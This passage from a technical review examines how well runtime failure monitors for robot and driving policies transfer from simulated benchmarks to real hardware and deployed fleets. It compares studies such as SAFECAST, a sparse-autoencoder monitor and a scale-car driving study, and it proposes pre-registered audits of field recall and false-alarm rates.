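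Using the altered runs only for calibration changes the monitor's threshold but not its score, which helps separate two parts of the gap. On the real robot with π0, using the runs only for calibration raised the average F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, while using them only for training raised it to 0.58. With π0-FAST, calibration alone changed almost nothing, and training alone raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81. By this measure, improving the score mattered more than adjusting the threshold.

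A second measure shows the opposite result for π0. Calibration alone raised it from 0.26 to 0.34, while training alone left it almost unchanged. *SAFECAST* calls this measure ROC-AUC, but it covers only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reach, so its values are not comparable with ordinary AUROC. Calibration doesn't change the monitor's scores, so most of the gain probably comes from thresholds that reach further along the curve.

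The improvement in this area was statistically significant in three of the four settings after correcting for multiple tests. The tests used 30 random seeds, so they mainly measure chance variation in training and calibration, not how much the result would vary with a new set of robot runs.

The monitor generally did worse when the researchers added further changes, including different lighting and table textures, than when they used only distracting objects and reworded instructions. An operator therefore needs to know which changes the fleet encounters.

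Simulated runs can still be useful for training. A monitor trained in simulation, with its threshold calibrated on altered real runs, had an average F1 of 0.52 on the robot, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on a smaller set of real runs.

### A near-perfect score in simulation and a weaker one on a robot

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.991 in one simulated test and at most 0.84 on a real robot. The monitor uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a policy's internal values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The monitor keeps the features that reliably match a describable fact, such as "the gripper is near the bowl". Its failure score depends on which of these features are active, for how long, and how often they switch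 on and off.

| Test | How much of a failed run the monitor received | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | All of it, up to the time limit | 0.991 (0.980 to 1.000) |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated bell task | Opening frames only | 0.72 (0.63 to 0.81) |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated pot task | Opening frames only | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.65) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | Until the operator stopped it | 0.70 (0.44 to 0.95) |
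| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | Until the operator stopped it | 0.60 (0.33 to 0.86) |

The simulated results alone range from 0.58 to 0.991, so comparing the highest of them with a robot result reveals little about the effect of real hardware. The amount of evidence in each recording seems to matter more. In the pot task with LingBot-VLA, 58 of the 91 failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, and the scored frames had ended by then.

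On the robot, the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed recording came after the failure onset, compared with 64 to 66% in simulated runs with OpenVLA. To check whether the small number of robot attempts could explain the weak results instead, Ahmed and colleagues cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of episodes. The median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00.

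This makes a shortage of data a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that the short recordings caused the gap. One way to test this directly would be to cut off the simulated failures two seconds after onset and score them again. If AUROC fell to about 0.7, short recordings could explain most of the gap, but if it stayed near 0.99, the cameras, the physics or the tasks would be more likely causes.

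The 0.84 comes from the best variant on the pot-and-lid task, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.00. Ahmed and colleagues fixed all the variants beforehand but chose the best one after seeing the results, so 0.84 is somewhat optimistic. A different variant was best at stacking cups, with 0.70.

The best variant caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. The 95% Wilson intervals are 43 to 90% for recall and 2 to 47% for the false-alarm rate. On a fleet where 1% of episodes fail, precision would be about 1% at the worst ends of these ranges and 29% at the best. The robot test is therefore too small to predict field performance, even if field conditions match the test exactly.

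### What carried over from a simulated car to a physical one

In an older driving study, *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made a closer comparison. They drove a 1:16-scale car round an 11-metre track and compared it with simulated copies of both, matching the camera, speed and steering range. They trained three kinds of neural network to follow the lane, each once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 physical laps. Each of the six trained networks then drove 50 laps.

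Steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and the physical car for any network. The car's position in the lane did differ, though negligibly for one of the three networks. The networks' uncertainty, measured by how much the steering command varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, was higher on the physical car, with differences ranging from negligible to large.

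This suggests that matching the simulator's inputs to the real ones is not enough for a runtime monitor's results to carry over to the field. The steering commands had much the same distribution in the simulator and on the physical car, yet the physical car's path was less smooth. An uncertainty threshold set in the simulator would probably raise too many false alarms on the physical car. However, the networks were trained separately for the simulator and the physical car, so some of the differences may come from the training data instead of the simulator.

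Stocco and colleagues then disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise. In 165 of 285 conditions (58%), the simulated and physical cars did equally well or badly. The physical car did worse in 76 conditions and the simulated one in 44. With adversarial images, designed to make the network steer wrongly, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 conditions and the physical car in none. Because the direction of the gap depended on the fault, no single correction factor would have converted simulated failure rates into physical ones.

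They also tested whether uncertainty in the simulator could predict physical failures. Of 86 conditions that the simulated car handled without failing, 25 made the physical car fail. Uncertainty was above the median for 21 of those 25 and for 21 of the other 61. As an alarm, above-median uncertainty had a recall of 84% (95% interval 65 to 94%) and a false-alarm rate of 34%.

Stocco and colleagues report that testing only the flagged conditions would miss severe failures in 5% of all conditions (4 of 86). There were 21 severe physical failures, so the alarm missed 19% of them. The study covers one small car on one track with no traffic, so its numbers should not be applied to robot arms.

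### Predicting the field rates before an audit

The most convincing check is to predict a monitor's field recall and false-alarm rate before deployment, then audit the same monitor at the same threshold. Explaining a gap between benchmark and field results afterwards is too easy, because some combination of the five possible causes will fit almost any result.

None of the studies above used a monitor's benchmark detection rate to predict its detection rate in the field. Xu and colleagues, *SAFECAST* and Ahmed and colleagues report simulated and robot results side by side, but they don't use one to predict the other in advance, and their robot runs took place in laboratories. Stocco and colleagues compared simulated and physical driving condition by condition, but they studied whether the car would fail, not how often a runtime monitor would catch the failure.

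For the example fleet, the check could go as follows.

1. The evaluator fixes the policy, the monitor, the threshold and the definition of failure.
2. The evaluator predicts recall from the class recalls and the field's mix of failures, and predicts the false-alarm rate from successes in field-like conditions. The predictions here are 80% and 5%, each with an interval.
3. The evaluator writes down which results would count as a miss, and gives the document to somebody who won't change it.
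4. The fleet runs in shadow mode, and reviewers audit the alarms and a random sample of the silent episodes.

The false-alarm prediction is easy to test because nearly all episodes succeed. If 1% of episodes fail, the predicted rates should produce about 58 alarms in 1,000 episodes, give or take 14. If the false-alarm rate were instead 26.5%, there would be about 270, and the operator would notice before anyone had labelled a recording. Labelling a sample of the alarms would then rule out a sudden rise in failures as the cause.

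Checking a recall prediction takes far more work. In the audit of 1,225 silent episodes described in the previous section, the operator rejects a prediction of 20 misses if reviewers find six or more. If recall were really 60%, the operator would reject the prediction only about 70% of the time, so passing the audit is only modest evidence that the prediction is right. Repeating the check at other sites or after updates would show how large the errors usually are, and the operator could widen the ranges of later predictions to match.

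If the field rates don't match the prediction, the evaluator can first recalculate recall using the actual mix of failures instead of the assumed one. If that doesn't explain the difference, the evaluator can reset the threshold using half of the labelled field successes and measure the rates on the rest of the audit. Any remaining difference may come from the sensors, the physics or a kind of failure that nobody tested. The new threshold needs its own prediction and a new audit, because the evaluator has already used these labels to choose it.

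### Whether a benchmark can still pick the best monitor

An operator who only has to choose between monitors may not need accurate detection rates. If every monitor gets worse by a similar amount in the field, the one that does best on the benchmark will still be the best choice.

Some evidence suggests that detection results in simulation carry over to real robots. The monitor that had extra training and calibration runs beat SAFE on average in both simulated settings and both real ones. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a score that measures how unusual the current observation is did best both in simulation and on the robots. It ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 hardware comparisons.

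Lower rankings were less consistent between simulation and hardware. A score based on the distance to clusters of familiar observations ranked in the top three in only 3 of the 16 simulated comparisons but in 7 of the 12 on hardware. Sentinel's action check ranked in the top three in 9 of the simulated comparisons, but Xu and colleagues left it out of the robot tests because it was too slow, taking 1.45 seconds per step compared with about 0.04 for the best-performing score.

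Ahmed and colleagues report less encouraging results. They used AUROC to compare their monitor with one that reads all of the policy's internal values and with a variant that takes the highest of three scores.

| Monitor | Simulated, object tasks | Simulated, goal tasks | Robot, pot and lid | Robot, cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internal values | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Named features | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
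| Highest of three scores | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Of the three variants, the one that came first in both simulated columns came last in both robot columns, so an operator who chose by the simulated results would have picked the worst one for the robot. However, the policies and tasks also changed between simulation and robot, and the intervals overlap so much that the reversal could be chance.

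The ranking of two monitors can also reverse between benchmark and field even when their recall and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose monitor A has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while monitor B has 70% and 2%. On a benchmark where half the runs fail, A has the higher F1, 0.90 against 0.81. On the example fleet, B has the higher F1, 0.38 against 0.15, because A catches 90 failures and raises 990 false alarms, while B catches 70 and raises 198. Each extra failure that A catches comes with about 40 extra false alarms, which may be acceptable for a robot that handles glass but is surely too many for one that sorts plastic cups.

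Operators can reasonably use benchmark results to shortlist monitors if they compare recall at a false-alarm rate they can tolerate and weight each class of failure by how often it occurs in their fleet. But a benchmark ranking can't show whether even the best monitor is worth running, because that depends on its actual recall and precision in the field.
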